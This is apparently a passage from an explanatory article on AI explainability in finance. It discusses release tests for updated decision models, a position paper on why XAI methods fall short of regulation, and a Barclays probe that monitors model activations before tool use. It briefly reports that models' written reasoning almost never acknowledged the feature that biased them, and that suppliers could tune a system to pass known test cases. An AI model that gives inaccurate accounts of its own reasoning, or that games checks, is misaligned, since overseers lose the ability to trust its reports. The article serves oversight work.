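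- **Release it with extra checks.** The employer could run both versions for a while and have a recruiter read every rejection where the reasons differ, which would be about 30% of them.
- **Release it and accept the errors.** Applicants would get more correct decisions and fewer unsupported reasons overall, but some would get a worse reason than before.
- **Keep the old version.** This avoids the new errors at the cost of about 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications.

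Fixing the new version first seems best here, because 18 unsupported reasons exceed the limit the employer chose in advance. The drop in agreement justifies reading the differences, but it shouldn't block the update alone. The employer shouldn't pair the new version's decisions with the old version's reasons. Agreement would return to about 92%, but the reasons would come from a model that no longer makes the decisions.

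The employer should also avoid updating during a hiring round, so that two applicants for one job don't get different reasons because they applied a week apart. If a supplier can change its model without notice, running the same cases every week may reveal any changes. The employer should withhold some of the cases from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to pass them, and add recent ones as jobs and résumés change.

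### The case that no current method is good enough

In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that tests like these can't close the gap because explainable AI (XAI) methods are themselves inadequate for language models. They compare the methods with six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater".

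Model-generated reasons face three main technical objections. Exact SHAP would need far too many calculations, because it tests every combination of tokens. LIME's rankings are unstable. Models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their outputs. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had biased it.

The last objection is strong against free text and against any system in which a language model both decides and explains. LIME's instability matters only to a bank that uses LIME. The objection to SHAP depends on what counts as an input. A file of 500 tokens has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, more than any computer could ever run. If the bank divides the same file into ten facts, there are only 1,024, and it could run them all for an important case. Someone would still have to choose the ten facts, and the model's output might vary between runs.

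A scoring model avoids all three problems because its reason comes from the calculation that produced the decision. Guo and colleagues call for either fundamental advances in interpretability or "deployment constraints matching current capabilities". One such constraint would be to have a language model only rate the evidence, while ordinary code makes the decision.

Financial rules also require less than the paper's title suggests. The paper analyses credit, trading and financial advice, not money laundering. A bank reporting the grocer has to explain why it finds his deposits suspicious, and an investigator can do that from the account records without knowing how the model works. The main US guidance on models doesn't cover the language model.

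The argument is much stronger for credit. If a language model refused the grocer a credit line, the bank would have to state accurately which factors the model had used, and the model's own account would be poor evidence of them. Even so, lenders generally have to give only the main reasons, not a full description of the computation. India's central bank, for example, requires lenders to give "the main reason or reasons" in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

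Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models, according to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*. The ICML position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* criticizes how often people generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. Using explanations in a release test that can delay an update gives them some practical effect.

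### Monitoring the inside of a model

Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, are working on the interpretability that Guo and colleagues want. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they built a monitor that reads a model's activations just before the model acts and predicts whether it needs a tool, such as a database lookup, and how risky its next tool use would be. For the grocer's alert, such a monitor might warn that the model should open the customer's file, where the clerk's note is, before writing a reason.

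The monitor first separates the activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model labels some of these features by summarising the texts that activate them most. A simple classifier, called a probe, then makes the prediction from selected features.

The probe was correct about whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of test steps for one model and 71.4% for another. In a replay of 760 tasks, the first model skipped a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. It also wrongly flagged 23% of the test steps that needed no tool.

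The first model's risk predictions were 90.3% correct, only slightly better than always answering "low", since 88.8% of the actions were low-risk. But the probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, and a program that always answered "low" would have missed all of them.

The features are still crude evidence for an auditor. Some of the strongest signals that a tool was needed had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". When the researchers removed the ten strongest features, the probe changed its answer in 4 of 10 steps. This shows what the probe relied on, but the researchers say it doesn't establish what caused the model's choice. A probe that read the raw activations was more accurate on the same kind of data, but the researchers prefer the version whose features a person can inspect.

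Their earlier paper, *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025), used features to flag biased language in loan applications. The method flagged a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk, but not one about a stable job and a good credit score. The published table contains only five sentences, which the researchers invented, so it can't show how well the method would work on real files.

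Nothing published appears to show Barclays using the monitor on customers' cases, though Risk.net interviewed the two researchers in October 2026 for a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. A bank that uses a model through a supplier's interface usually can't read the model's activations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this kind of interpretability as "not yet a compliance instrument", which seems right. The bank could use the monitor's warnings to choose which alerts to check first, but an investigator would still have to open the grocer's file and read the note.
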